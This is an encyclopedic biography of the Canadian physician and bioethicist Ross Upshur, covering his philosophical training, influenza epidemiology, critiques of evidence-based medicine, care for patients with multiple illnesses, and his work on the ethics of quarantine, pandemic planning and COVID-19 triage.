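# Ross Upshur: physician, bioethicist and critic of medical evidence, and how he came to write on AI

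## Training in philosophy, medicine and epidemiology, and seven years of rural practice

Ross Upshur is a Canadian family physician, philosopher and epidemiologist who has been a professor at the University of Toronto since 1998. The university's profile, *Ross Edward Upshur*, also lists him as head of its division of clinical public health. He wrote a 2019 briefing on AI and family medicine for the Canadian foundation AMS Healthcare. In *Clinical judgement in the era of big data and predictive analytics*, an article on how clinicians reason about what is wrong with a particular patient and what to do about it, Chin‐Yee and Upshur argued that reasoning through patients' stories will remain indispensable even as machine learning (computer methods that find patterns in data) enters the clinic.

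By then Upshur had been a physician for about thirty years. Before that he had studied philosophy, earning an honours BA from the University of Winnipeg in 1982. His staff profile at the Dalla Lana Faculty of Public Health, *Ross E. G. Upshur*, lists Winnipeg's gold medal in philosophy, a prize for work on Plato and another in political philosophy. He received a master's degree from Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, in 1983, with a thesis called *Prejudice and Understanding: A Study of Hans-Georg Gadamer's Philosophical Hermeneutics*.

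### Gadamer on prejudice and understanding

Hermeneutics is the philosophy of interpretation. It grew out of practical rules for reading difficult texts, especially scripture and law. Gadamer (1900–2002), a German philosopher who had studied with Martin Heidegger, widened it into an account of how people understand anything. He set out this account mainly in *Truth and Method*, published in German in 1960.

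Gadamer wanted to recover an older and more neutral sense of "prejudice" than the everyday one of an unfair opinion. His word, *Vorurteil*, literally means a pre-judgement, and he used it for a judgement that people already hold before they examine a matter. For example, someone who finds an old letter in an attic assumes that it is a letter and not a handwriting exercise, that the writer meant it seriously, and that "the note" in the second line is a debt. Some of these assumptions may be wrong, but a reader with no assumptions could not make sense of the writing at all.

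On this view, a reader comes to understand a text by revising such assumptions while reading. The first lines of the letter suggest a meaning for the whole. When a later line does not fit (the note turns out to be a musical one), the reader revises that meaning and returns to the opening with different expectations. Philosophers call this movement between part and whole the hermeneutic circle. The reader is never free of prior commitments, but at best ends up with better ones, having been able to correct the earlier ones against the text.

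This could seem to give bigotry a philosophical excuse, and *Prejudice, Reason and Force* (2009) says that perhaps no other part of Gadamer's book drew so much controversy. The essay argues that Gadamer was not defending parochial or wilful readings, but claiming that all human knowledge is finite and always rests partly on unstated judgements and concerns. Gadamer did separate legitimate prejudices from those that reason has to overcome. It is harder to explain how people can tell which of their own prejudices are legitimate, since an interpretation can be coherent, and even seem illuminating, while still relying on a bad assumption.

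Gadamer also wrote essays on medicine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer*, and other philosophers have since described doctors as interpreters. The essay *Clinical interpretation*, for example, compares the physician with a literary critic reading a novel and a judge applying a law. The physician's "texts" include the illness as the patient experiences it, the story that emerges from taking a history, and the patient's body.

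Upshur made the connection in print sixteen years after the thesis. *Priors and Prejudice* (Upshur, 1999) compares Gadamer's account with the Bayesian view of probability as a degree of belief that should change with evidence. A Bayesian starts with a prior, the belief held before the new evidence arrives. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of having some disease, and orders a test that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive, but so do 90 of the 900 healthy ones. A positive result therefore raises the chance to 50%. With a prior of 1%, the same result would raise it only to about 8%.

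That is close to what Gadamer meant by prejudice, and Upshur argued that Gadamer's account offers "a provocative model of clinical reasoning", with implications for evidence-based medicine. The match is imperfect, because a prior is a number that a doctor can write down and argue about, while many of Gadamer's prejudices are tacit. They also come in earlier, when the doctor decides which complaint matters or which diseases are worth considering, and those choices have to be made before Bayes' rule can be applied. Still, Upshur himself drew the connection between his thesis and his later work.

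### From philosophy to McMaster

Upshur left philosophy partly for practical reasons. In *Exploring new ideas in medicine and the future of technology in healthcare*, an episode of the University of Toronto family medicine department's podcast Small Changes Big Impact, he said the outlook for people with philosophy doctorates was "not particularly rosy". He had no pre-medical degree and applied to only one medical school, McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario. He wrote in his application essay that he would be "guilty of a grievous lie" if he called medicine a lifelong ambition, and he suspects that this line won him the interview.

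Upshur had already worked in hospitals as an orderly through high school and his first degree, moving injured and sick people, cleaning up after them, and asking doctors and nurses what they saw on the X-rays. By his own account, he had picked up a good deal of clinical medicine before the first lecture. He was 61 when he recalled this, so his account may be tidier than the decision was at the time, but a single application does not suggest a long-held plan.

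Upshur received his MD in 1986 from McMaster, the school where evidence-based medicine got its name. This movement aims to base clinical decisions on research that doctors have systematically searched for and appraised, giving most weight to randomised trials. In these trials, chance decides which patients get a treatment, so the groups should be alike in most other respects. If one group does better, the treatment is the likely reason.

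Zimerman (2013), in *Evidence-Based Medicine*, traces the term "evidence-based medicine" to a short editorial that Gordon Guyatt, a young member of McMaster's faculty, wrote for the *ACP Journal Club* nearly three years before October 1993. Guyatt told JAMA (2022) that the story began in 1990, when he took over McMaster's residency programme in internal medicine. According to CIAP's *History of evidence-based practice*, an Australian government page for clinicians, Guyatt's group wanted to move away from intuition, unsystematic experience, and reasoning from how a disease works in the body.

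In one of the movement's early teaching cases, a junior doctor admits a previously healthy man of 43 who has just had a first seizure and will want to know whether he will have another. Under the older approach, the doctor asks a senior colleague and passes on the answer. Under the newer one, the doctor turns the man's worry into a precise question, searches the literature for studies that followed similar patients, checks whether those studies are sound, and gives him the figures.

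In 1996 David Sackett, who had founded McMaster's department of clinical epidemiology, described evidence-based decisions as a combination of research evidence, clinical expertise and the patient's own values and circumstances, according to CIAP. Combining them is much harder when they disagree, a problem Upshur would later discuss at length.

Upshur graduated from medical school about five years before the term "evidence-based medicine" appeared. Sackett's department was already there, and some of its thinking probably reached the medical students, but how much reached Upshur is unclear. His essay *Looking for Rules in a World of Exceptions* (2005) describes him as a clinician and teacher who had spent the past decade trying to apply the movement's tenets. This suggests that his serious engagement with it began in the mid-1990s, when he was training in Toronto for the second time.

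### Rural practice

After his medical degree, Upshur did an internship in general hospital work at Toronto Western Hospital in 1986–87. He then worked in rural family practice in southern Ontario. Hennick Bridgepoint Hospital, where he later directed research, and the Council of Canadian Academies' *Ross Upshur* (2017) both give the length of this period as seven years. Only about six years separate the end of his internship in 1987 from the start of a residency in 1993, so the seven may include the internship or some overlap. He also did a traineeship in geriatrics, the medicine of old age, at McMaster in 1991.

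Upshur's rural work was primary care, the general medical care that patients turn to first and return to over the years. In Canada, family physicians provide most of it. They see problems that nobody has yet diagnosed. A patient's tiredness, for example, may come from anaemia, depression, heart failure or caring for a new baby, and the family doctor has to decide which of these to pursue before any specialist is involved. The doctor also sees the same patients for years and knows what is usual for each of them.

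The range is wider still in the country, because a small town can't keep many specialists busy. A column from the Society of Rural Physicians of Canada describes a town with too little work for an orthopaedic surgeon but enough for a general surgeon who also does some orthopaedics and the occasional caesarean. The column also claims that health systems built around family doctors have lower death rates. The society has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its description of the work is less contentious.

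Upshur told the podcast Small Changes Big Impact that family medicine takes in anything that can happen to a human being, and that being present for another person through it is the greatest gift a doctor can be given. He was describing family medicine as a whole and did not, at least there, trace any particular idea to his rural years.

### Counting influenza

In 1993 Upshur went back to Toronto for a four-year residency in community medicine, the specialty in which doctors look after the health of populations rather than individual patients. He was chief resident from June 1996 to January 1997, and in 1997 he became a fellow of the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada. It is not clear from the podcast why he left rural practice for this. The closest he comes to an explanation is to call himself restless, with "a kind of variant of intellectual ADHD", and to say he can never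 stay settled at one thing for long.

During the residency Upshur also completed an MSc in epidemiology, the study of how disease is distributed in populations and why. In his 1997 thesis, *Measuring the Impact of Influenza on Hospitalizations of the Elderly in Ontario*, he asked how many more old people end up in hospital when influenza is going round.

Hospital records are a poor guide to who had influenza. An old woman who catches it may be admitted a week later with pneumonia, or with heart failure brought on by the infection, and her record may not mention influenza. One way around this is to compare counts of the virus and of hospital admissions over time, instead of looking at individual patients.

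In *Time-Series Analysis of the Relation between Influenza Virus and Hospital Admissions*, Upshur, Knight and Goel (1999) did this for the whole of Ontario. They compared the presence of circulating influenza virus with all hospital admissions of people over 65 between 1988 and 1993 for pneumonia, chronic lung disease and congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up.

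The easy way to compare two such series is Pearson's correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Researchers can also shift one series by a week or two before comparing, in case admissions lag behind the virus. But two series can correlate just because both are seasonal, as snow shovel sales and pneumonia would because both rise in winter. A week with many admissions also usually follows another such week, so fifty weeks of data provide less information than fifty independent observations would.

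The study's main method, the autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) transfer function model, deals with both problems. The name is forbidding but its parts are manageable. "Autoregressive" means that the model predicts each value partly from the values just before it. "Integrated" means that it can work with changes from one period to the next, which removes a steady drift. "Moving average" means that it lets a random jolt in one period carry over into the next few. The transfer function then ties one series to the other. In simplified form:

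admissions(*t*) = constant + *b*₀ × virus(*t*) + *b*₁ × virus(*t* − 1) + … + noise(*t*)

Here *t* is the period, each *b* measures how strongly the virus at a given delay is associated with admissions, and the noise term has its own ARIMA pattern. In the standard procedure, the analyst first models the virus series and subtracts what its own past predicts, then applies the same filter to the admissions series. This leaves the unexpected part of each series. If unexpected jumps in influenza tend to come with unexpected jumps in admissions, the shared winter pattern is a much less likely explanation for the association.

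The link was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, for pneumonia in all five years and for chronic lung disease in four. It was inconsistent for heart failure. Upshur and colleagues also found that simple correlations on the same data tended to overstate the association. They concluded that estimates of the harm from influenza should include chronic lung disease, and that further studies should control better for other factors.

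That last reservation is serious because other winter viruses and cold snaps can come and go at about the same time as influenza, and a model that includes only influenza may count their effects as influenza's. Two province-wide series also can't show that any given patient had the virus.

In a companion article, *Measuring the Impact of Influenza on the Hospital Admission Rates*, Upshur and Goel (2000) examined which elderly people were affected by comparing admission rates by age and sex over the same five influenza seasons. Pneumonia admissions rose significantly in every season for both men and women. Admissions for chronic respiratory disease also rose every season in the two youngest elderly age groups.

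In this analysis, heart failure admissions rose in all five seasons among the oldest men and among women in the two oldest groups, in four of five among the younger groups of men, and in three of five among the youngest women. This is much more consistent than the time-series result for the same condition and years. A likely reason is that a rise over a whole influenza season includes the effects of everything else that happens in those months, while the time-series model measures admissions that rise and fall with the virus itself. Grouping everyone over 65 together may also hide a real effect in the oldest patients. The two articles don't show which explanation is correct.

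The year after finishing the degree, Upshur joined Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre, a large Toronto hospital, as a family physician and took up the post at the University of Toronto. He was about forty, and within two years he was running Sunnybrook's primary care research unit.

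## Research on evidence and on patients with several illnesses

Upshur stayed at Sunnybrook as a staff physician until 2013 and directed its Primary Care Research Unit from 2000 to 2010. The unit was part of the hospital's department of family and community medicine, so he was studying general practice where he saw his own patients. From 2005 to 2015 he also held the Canada Research Chair in Primary Care Research, a federally funded professorship. Hennick Bridgepoint Hospital calls him the first family physician to receive a Canada Research Chair.

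From July 2014 to 2022, Upshur was scientific director of the Bridgepoint Collaboratory for Research and Innovation, the research group of a Toronto hospital for people with complex and long-term illness. The Collaboratory develops and tests ways of caring for such patients and teaches these methods to others. From 2015 to 2022 he also helped lead the Lunenfeld-Tanenbaum Research Institute, which belongs to the same hospital group, Sinai Health. The University of Toronto lists him as associate director there, the institute's page *Dr. Ross Upshur* lists him as assistant director, and the Council of Canadian Academies uses both titles on one page.

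The College of Family Physicians of Canada named Upshur Family Medicine Researcher of the Year in 2015 and also named him one of 20 pioneers of family medicine research. Much of his research was about what medical evidence is, and much of the rest was about patients for whom little medical evidence exists.

### What evidence is

Upshur (2000), in *Seven characteristics of medical evidence*, called evidence provisional, defeasible, emergent, incomplete, constrained, collective and asymmetric. Some of these terms overlap, and his later essays help explain them. Evidence is provisional and defeasible because new findings can overturn it. It is emergent and incomplete because research keeps producing more of it and never finishes. It is constrained because researchers may not run some studies, such as a trial that assigns people at random to smoke for thirty years. It is collective because a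 community of researchers produces and checks it. "Asymmetric" probably means that some specialties have much more evidence than others.

Upshur argued that fallibilism is the theory of knowledge that best fits this list. It holds that any belief, even a well-supported one, may turn out to be wrong. He took much of it from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce (1839–1914). A fallibilist can still have good reasons to act on a belief, but should be ready to drop it.

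In *A Call to Integrate Ethics and Evidence-Based Medicine*, Upshur (2013) applied this to treatment decisions. A study's estimate has a range of uncertainty, and even a correct estimate may not hold for a particular patient. Suppose a large trial finds that a drug cuts the five-year risk of stroke from 10% to 8%. Of every 100 people who take it, about 90 would not have had a stroke anyway, 8 have one despite the drug, and 2 avoid one because of it. A doctor can't tell from the trial who those two will be, and the next trial may change the figure. Upshur therefore called evidence "a provisional departure point" for deciding what to do.

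He had already questioned the word "based" in "evidence-based medicine". Upshur (2002), in *If not evidence, then what?*, linked evidence-based medicine to foundationalism, the view that knowledge rests on a foundation of secure beliefs. Trial results make a poor foundation because later trials may overturn them. He asked whether medicine needs a base at all, and drew on recent philosophy of science to argue that it needs several perspectives. He did not want to use values as the foundation either. Upshur (2014), in *Does medicine need a base?*, suggested giving up the search for foundations altogether.

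*Meaning and measurement*, by Upshur, VanDenKerkhof and Goel, divides evidence by whether it is qualitative or quantitative and by whether it is general or personal. A trial is quantitative and general, while a patient's own blood pressure readings would be quantitative and personal. An interview study of many patients would be qualitative and general, and one patient's account of being ill would be qualitative and personal.

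In his 2013 essay, Upshur also objects to how the standard method treats values. It considers only the patient's values, and only when the doctor applies the research. But values also shape the earlier choices of which question to study and which outcome to measure. A trial of a dementia drug may use a memory score because it is easy to collect, even though the family mainly wants to know whether they can leave the patient alone for an afternoon.

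### Replies, and the opposite criticism

Defenders of evidence-based medicine can accept nearly all of this and still ask what doctors should rely on instead. *What kind of evidence is it that Evidence-Based Medicine advocates want* (Haynes, 2002) gives a good example in their support. Some strokes happen because an artery feeding the brain has narrowed. Surgeons learned to route blood around the narrowing by joining an artery outside the skull to one just inside it. The operation increased blood flow, which on physiological grounds was what the brain needed. By 1985 surgeons had published about 200 reports on series of patients, and almost all of them interpreted the results as showing a benefit.

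Then a large randomised trial found that the operation did not reduce strokes. Patients whose bypass carried more blood were worse off. Surgeons soon stopped using the operation to prevent further strokes. Later trials found that a different operation, which clears a narrowed artery in the neck, substantially benefited patients with symptoms and severe narrowing, but not those with mild narrowing or no symptoms.

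So trials may be fallible, but here they corrected mistaken conclusions drawn from clinical experience and physiological reasoning. Haynes also conceded that the movement's founders had not paid much attention to the philosophy of science, that nobody had shown convincingly that patients do better when their doctors practise evidence-based medicine, and that there was no satisfactory way to apply findings about groups to individuals.

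Djulbegovic, Guyatt and Ashcroft answered the philosophical charge more directly in *Epistemologic Inquiries in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2009). They denied that the movement, which Guyatt had named, has any rigorous theory of knowledge, and described it as an evolving set of working rules that borrows from all the main philosophical traditions. Hutchison and Rogers, in *Challenging the epistemological foundations of EBM*, do find a theory in it, though a different one from the theory Upshur found. They think it relies on reliabilism, which judges a belief by whether the process that produced it usually gets things right.

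On either reading, the foundationalism charge looks weak, because doctors can rank methods by how often they mislead without treating any of them as certain. The replies do less to answer the criticisms about values and the individual patient, though Haynes and Upshur hold fairly similar views on the individual patient. Upshur never proposed ignoring trials, and he called the aim of avoiding biased and arbitrary decisions laudable. In a 2009 essay, *Making the Grade*, he granted that the movement had matured considerably but still found good reasons to be unsatisfied with it.

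By 2020 he was also arguing with people who trusted medical research less than he did. The researcher John Ioannidis had argued in 2005 that most published findings are false, and the philosopher Jacob Stegenga had defended "medical nihilism", the view that we should have little confidence in medical treatments. Both arguments use Bayesian reasoning. Suppose researchers test 1,000 treatments, of which 100 work, and their studies detect 80 of those. If 5% of the 900 useless treatments also appear to work, there are 45 false positives, and 64% of the positive findings are true. If bias raises the 5% to 20%, there are 180 false positives, and 31% of the positive findings are true.

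Upshur and Goldenberg (2020), in *Countering medical nihilism by reconnecting facts and values*, accepted much of this diagnosis but rejected the despair. In their view, people despair only if they expected studies to deliver stable facts. They borrowed the philosopher Helen Longino's account of objectivity, which holds that science is objective to the extent that criticism can change it. This requires venues for criticism, a real response to it, shared standards, and equal intellectual authority among qualified people.

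Fallibilism does not raise the 31%, though. Someone who thinks any finding may be false might still have to admit that most findings in a particular field probably are. Upshur and Goldenberg are more persuasive about what to do next. But Stegenga also wants better research, including stricter standards and closer scrutiny of company studies, so they disagree less than the word "nihilism" suggests.

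They also discussed a proposal to lower the usual threshold for statistical significance from 0.05 to 0.005. Upshur had argued in 2001 that any single threshold is both too lax and too strict. A cheap and safe treatment may be worth trying even when the trial result does not meet the 0.05 threshold.

### The textbook

Upshur and the philosopher R. Paul Thompson put these arguments into an introduction for students, *Philosophy of Medicine* (Thompson and Upshur, 2018), which first appeared in 2017. The book also covers questions other than evidence, such as whether disease is a scientific concept or depends on values. According to the essay review *Recent work in the philosophy of medicine*, Thompson and Upshur heavily criticise randomised trials and want clinical medicine to make more use of theories and models, which are central to laboratory medicine.

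The review notes that they draw on Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses when groups are combined. Imagine two treatments, each given to 100 people:

| | Treatment A: recovered | Treatment B: recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 30 of 90 (33%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| All cases | 39 of 100 (39%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

Treatment A does better in both mild and severe cases, but looks much worse overall because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. Randomisation is a standard protection against this, so the paradox is more of a threat to non-randomised studies and carelessly pooled trials. The bypass operation is also an awkward case for anyone who wants to give physiological theory more weight, although a better theory of stroke might have predicted the failure.

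Upshur also supervised the doctorate of Jonathan Fuller, who finished in 2016. Fuller (2025) has since published a book on the subject, *The New Modern Medicine*.

### When guidelines collide

In *Understanding Clinical Complexity the Hard Way*, Upshur (2016) recalled that when he was a rural doctor in the mid-1980s, only a few of the patients he saw in a day had multimorbidity (several chronic diseases at once). Fifteen years later, at Sunnybrook, his patients were older and sicker, and even the younger ones had more chronic disease than he was used to. The practice was in a part of Toronto with many older people, but he thought primary care in general was heading the same way. People who survive a heart attack at 60 live long enough to get arthritis and diabetes as well.

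Over the same years, expert bodies had produced perhaps thousands of clinical practice guidelines, mostly for single diseases. *Adapting clinical guidelines to take account of multimorbidity* gives the example of an older person with chronic lung disease, type 2 diabetes, osteoporosis, high blood pressure and osteoarthritis. A treatment that is reasonable for one of these diseases can worsen another. Anti-inflammatory painkillers help the arthritis, but they can raise blood pressure and harm kidneys that diabetes has already damaged. Steroid tablets treat a flare-up of the lung disease, but they raise blood sugar, and repeated courses weaken the bones.

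The burden of treatment also adds up. *Beyond diagnosis* (Mangin, Heath and Jamoulle, 2012) cites a study in which following the guidelines for a patient with five chronic conditions would have meant taking 19 doses of 12 different drugs.

Writing a guideline for each combination isn't practical, because 20 common conditions give 4,845 possible sets of four. The research behind the existing guidelines may not fit these patients either, because trials often exclude people with multimorbidity, as Millar, Dowell and colleagues point out in *Clinical guidelines*. This is a stronger and more concrete version of Upshur's general claim that evidence is incomplete, because it identifies a large group of patients whom trials often leave out.

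In *Chronicity and complexity* (2008), Upshur and Tracy asked whether what is good for the diseases is always good for the patients. They argued for a new philosophy of care, in which doctors would work out with the patient what to aim for instead of looking for a single cause to reverse. In 2016 Upshur defined a complex patient as one whose needs exceed the time and information that any single provider has at that moment. He thought the best plan for such a patient was the simplest one that would meet the goals the patient, caregivers and clinicians had agreed on. Reaching agreement takes time because they often start with different goals.

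### The IMPACT clinic

Upshur and his Sunnybrook colleagues built a clinic around this idea, the Interprofessional Model of Practice for Aging and Complex Treatments (IMPACT). It took older people who had several chronic diseases and trouble with at least one activity of daily living. The team consisted of family physicians, a community nurse, a pharmacist, a physiotherapist, an occupational therapist, a dietitian and a social worker. They saw each patient together, with a family caregiver present. Tracy, Bell and colleagues (2013) report in *The IMPACT clinic* that appointments lasted one and a half to two hours.

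Professionals who see a patient separately often give different accounts of what is wrong. In the clinic they saw the patient together, so they could discuss their disagreements on the spot and admit what they were unsure of. *The assessment and treatment of a complex geriatric patient* describes "Mr K", who was 89, had several conditions and kept falling. His doctor was worried about his health and about the strain on his wife. Mr K wanted to stay at home, and the team had to decide whether he could and how to manage his illnesses.

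The team piloted the clinic in one practice, and three other sites modelled clinics on it. Tracy and colleagues reported positive feedback from patients, families, clinicians and trainees. A separate study, *Effect of an innovative model of complexity care on family caregiver experience*, used interviews with 13 caregivers. According to Upshur, patients and caregivers felt that they had enough time to be heard. That is valuable, but most people would probably like two hours with a whole team, and their approval doesn't show that patients fell less often or stayed out of hospital.

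The researchers planned a larger trial of *IMPACT Plus*, a version that added specialists. According to the registry entry, it would enrol 350 patients from April 2012 and compare their hospital admissions and emergency visits with those under usual care. In his 2016 essay, Upshur mentioned a controlled trial at several sites but gave no figures from it, and said the effect on cost and hospital use was much debated. He argued that hospital use may be the wrong measure, since very ill people will become unstable again however good their care is.

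That is a fair point about the sickest patients, but a comparison group would be equally sick, so a useful clinic could still show a difference. Upshur wrote that he was convinced after more than a decade of studying the model, but the published evidence for it is thin by the standards that evidence-based medicine applies to a new drug. The clinic has lasted, and Toronto Central Healthline's *IMPACT* still lists it at Sunnybrook.

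### Bridgepoint and the way home

Upshur had worked with Bridgepoint's researchers before he became their director. He co-authored *A scoping review and thematic classification of patient complexity* (Schaink, Kuluski and colleagues, 2012), which surveyed the literature on what makes patients complex. Besides multiple diseases, it identified heavy use of health services, mental health and cognitive problems, and social circumstances such as poor housing or too little money for food.

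Interviews in Ontario later supported the social part of that list. *The mismeasurement of complexity* (Webster, Rice and colleagues, 2019), which Upshur also co-wrote, drew on 51 interviews from a larger study of how primary care providers look after complex patients. The providers found patients hard to care for more because of their social and economic situation than because of their medical problems alone. A count of diagnoses in a health database would miss much of this.

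Such patients are at particular risk when they leave hospital. The hospital team may have stopped one drug and started two others, and if the family doctor isn't told, the patient may go home and take all three. Upshur's group had already adapted IMPACT for people going home from rehabilitation. *Building a Digital Bridge to Support Patient-Centered Care Transitions From Hospital to Home*, a 2020 study protocol he wrote with Steele Gray, Tang and colleagues, describes a plan to create a digital link between hospital and home for older adults with complex needs. The researchers intended to design it with the people who would use it, then put it into practice and evaluate it. Because the paper is a protocol, it reports no results.

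## Directing the Joint Centre for Bioethics and advising on epidemics

Upshur became director of the University of Toronto's Joint Centre for Bioethics (JCB) in 2006, while he still ran the research unit at Sunnybrook and held his Canada Research Chair. Bioethicists study moral questions in medicine and biology, and some work in hospitals, where they advise staff and families on hard cases. The JCB links bioethicists across the city. An encyclopedia entry on the science site Bionity, written while Upshur was director, describes a network of more than 180 professionals, about 30 of them working full-time in bioethics.

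Frederick Lowy, then the dean of medicine, founded the University of Toronto Joint Centre for Bioethics in the 1980s as the Centre for Bioethics. It became "joint" in 1995 through a partnership with four Toronto hospitals, under the physician Peter A. Singer (not the Australian philosopher Peter Singer). In 2002 the World Health Organization (WHO) made it a collaborating centre, the first in bioethics for 15 years. Upshur succeeded Singer and stayed until 2011, according to the centre's profile of him. Jennifer Gibson, who had worked with both men on pandemic planning, became director in April 2014, the centre announced.

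In September 2009, with a second wave of H1N1 influenza expected, the centre released nine papers for public discussion. According to Medical Xpress' *Medical ethics experts identify, address key issues in H1N1 pandemic* (2009), their topics included whether health workers must come to work during a serious pandemic, how far governments may restrict freedom and privacy, and what rich countries owe to poor ones. Upshur was already writing about such questions before he became director.

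### Four principles and a quarantine

Public health ethics is the study of what may be asked of people, or done to them, to protect a population's health. Upshur thought clinical ethics was a poor model for it. A doctor can usually ask a patient for consent, but a health officer who closes a school can't ask everyone affected, and the people who bear the burden may not be the ones who benefit.

Upshur's 2002 article *Principles for the Justification of Public Health Intervention* proposed four principles for deciding when authorities may limit people's freedom. The article did not cover screening, health promotion or research, according to *Adapted Summary of a Public Health Ethics Framework* (2016) by NCCHPP, a Canadian public health policy centre.

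The next year, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often deadly coronavirus disease, reached Toronto. Upshur was an associate medical officer of health in York Region, north of the city, and took charge of quarantining many people. He says in University Affairs' *It's complicated* that this experience led him to the ethics of epidemics, though the four principles were already in print.

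Quarantine keeps people who have been exposed to a disease, but have no symptoms, away from others until it is clear whether they will fall ill. Isolation keeps people who are already sick away from others. Quarantine is harder to justify because it also restricts people who never caught the disease. Upshur (2003), in *The Ethics of Quarantine*, applied his principles to it.

Under the **harm principle**, which comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, authorities may restrict people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Quarantine meets this standard only if the disease passes from person to person, so quarantine for anthrax would not. Quarantine for SARS did, since the disease was spreading rapidly to health workers.

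Under the principle of least restrictive means, authorities should try education and discussion before orders or detention. About 30,000 people in the Toronto area went into quarantine, and Toronto Public Health reported writing only 22 detention orders, or about one for every 1,400 people. Upshur noted that even if the true number were ten times higher, the compliance of everyone else would show impressive civic-mindedness. But some of them may have complied because they knew an order could follow.

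**Reciprocity** means that if society asks people to give up some freedom for others, it has to help them do so. People in quarantine need food, shelter and psychological support, and they should not lose their jobs or face discrimination for staying at home.

Under the 2002 version of the transparency principle, everyone with a legitimate stake should take part in the decision and have equal input. In 2003 Upshur asked only that officials explain their reasons clearly and allow appeals, which is probably all that health officers can manage when they have only days to act.

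The list doesn't include effectiveness, which the bioethicists Nancy Kass and James Childress had given an important place in their own frameworks. Upshur called this a double-edged sword. When SARS arrived in Toronto, nobody knew what caused it, how long symptoms took to appear or how long patients stayed infectious. If officers had waited for proof that quarantine worked, the disease might have spread further. He thought they should err on the side of safety, and that it was far better to have to defend an unnecessary quarantine than to have done nothing.

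This fits his view that medical evidence is always incomplete, but it is hard to reconcile with the second principle. A quarantine that doesn't help control a disease can't be the least restrictive way to control it, so officials need at least a rough estimate of the benefit. Upshur was also judging a policy he had helped carry out. He did ask officials to keep updating their criteria for exposure to avoid confining people needlessly.

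*The Politics of Disease Epidemics*, a review of several outbreaks, lists the Toronto quarantine among decisions based on questionable evidence. It also cites a telephone survey, led by Upshur's colleague Shawn Tracy, in which people in the area considered quarantine necessary and effective. The survey is good evidence that the public accepted the policy, but respondents could hardly have known whether it worked.

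Other writers have since used the principles well beyond epidemics. *Where the public health principles meet the individual* applies them to compulsory psychiatric treatment outside hospital, and stresses that a measure must meet all four. *The ethics of community water fluoridation* compares them with Childress's list and finds much overlap.

### Planning for an influenza pandemic

After SARS, Upshur and his colleagues wrote a paper for the *British Medical Journal* on the outbreak's ethical lessons. He then joined a JCB working group on pandemic influenza, which health officials feared would come next. The group's report, *Stand on Guard for Thee* (Upshur, Faith and colleagues, 2005), takes its title from the Canadian national anthem. It lists Upshur first among the group's seven members, who included Singer, still the centre's director.

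The report gives planners ten values to weigh: individual liberty, protection of the public from harm, proportionality, privacy, the duty to provide care, reciprocity, equity, trust, solidarity and stewardship. It also sets five standards for their decision-making, which should be reasonable, open, inclusive, responsive to new information, and accountable. Upshur's four principles all appear in some form. Most of the additions cover matters that the principles did not, such as how to share out scarce drugs.

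The working group then applied the values to four problems: health workers' duty to provide care, restrictions such as quarantine, the allocation of scarce resources, and travel advisories. It wanted governments to decide in advance who would shop for people in quarantine, pay their bills and replace their lost income.

The group found that medicine had once been much clearer about the duty to care. The Canadian Medical Association's 1922 code required physicians to face the danger of an epidemic even at the risk of their lives. Its 2004 code, revised a year after SARS, gave no clear guidance. Upshur has argued that doctors and nurses have this duty, because if they won't look after the sick, it is hard to see who will. He adds that they must get proper equipment and support in return. The report also recommended disability insurance and death benefits.

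The framework did not specify which value should take priority when two conflict. Upshur told the student newspaper The Varsity that the report was not a how-to guide (*Making moral decisions in a health care crisis*, 2008). *Pandemic influenza preparedness*, the journal version of the framework, also warns against adopting it uncritically, because it relied heavily on Toronto's experience of SARS and another society might emphasise other values. Institutions and researchers around the world used and cited the framework during COVID-19, according to *Children as an afterthought during COVID-19*.

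Upshur's group also took such questions to the public, in two national surveys and a series of town halls. People generally said that the first health workers sent to the front line should be the young and healthy without families, followed by the young and healthy with families, provided someone looked after those families. Older workers with conditions such as diabetes came last. Upshur contrasted this preparation with what happened at a hospital that flooded during Hurricane Katrina, where the police, the fire department and the Coast Guard each wanted to evacuate different patients because nobody had agreed on priorities beforehand.

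### COVID-19 and the last ventilator

In 2014, Upshur sat on a WHO expert panel on the ethics of Ebola. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he co-chaired the WHO's ethics working group on the disease and was a member of Ontario's bioethics table, according to the university's Institute for Pandemics. The Dalla Lana Faculty of Public Health lists a 2022 article on WHO guidance for vaccine trials among his publications. Once regulators have authorised one vaccine, researchers have to decide whether they may still give volunteers in the next trial a placebo.

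In March 2020, intensive care units in Italy and New York were overflowing, and Ontario's Ministry of Health wanted advice on critical care triage, which means deciding who should get life support if there isn't enough for everyone. The table, which the JCB led, began work in the first week of March, and by 28 March the provincial agency Ontario Health had a protocol to send to hospitals.

The 2005 report had urged governments to involve staff and the public in choosing the criteria for access to ventilators, but there was no public consultation on Ontario's critical care triage protocol. According to Policy Options' *Proceed with caution with Ontario's critical care triage protocol* (2020), bioethicists and physicians drafted it without any representatives of marginalised groups, and people outside the hospitals learned of it only when several organisations obtained a copy. More than 200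 disability organisations and 4,800 individuals signed an open letter of protest from one of these organisations, the ARCH Disability Law Centre.

ARCH Disability Law Centre's *ARCH Letter on Clinical Triage Protocol* (2020) objected above all to the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill). The score depends partly on how active people are and how much help they need. A young woman with cerebral palsy who uses a wheelchair and needs help to dress could score as frail, although neither fact shows that she would die of COVID-19. Doctors had designed the scale for elderly patients, and researchers had not widely validated it for people under 65 or people with disabilities. The protocol also listed conditions, including Parkinson's disease, that could lower a patient's priority. ARCH wanted doctors to judge each patient's risk of dying from COVID-19.

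Members of the bioethics table met ARCH and other groups between April and August 2020 and sent the ministry a revised framework in September. Ontario Health withdrew the March protocol in October. Downar, Smith and colleagues (2022) published a later version of the framework in a medical journal as *A framework for critical care triage during a major surge*. Upshur is one of the paper's 13 authors, but not one of the five who wrote the first draft.

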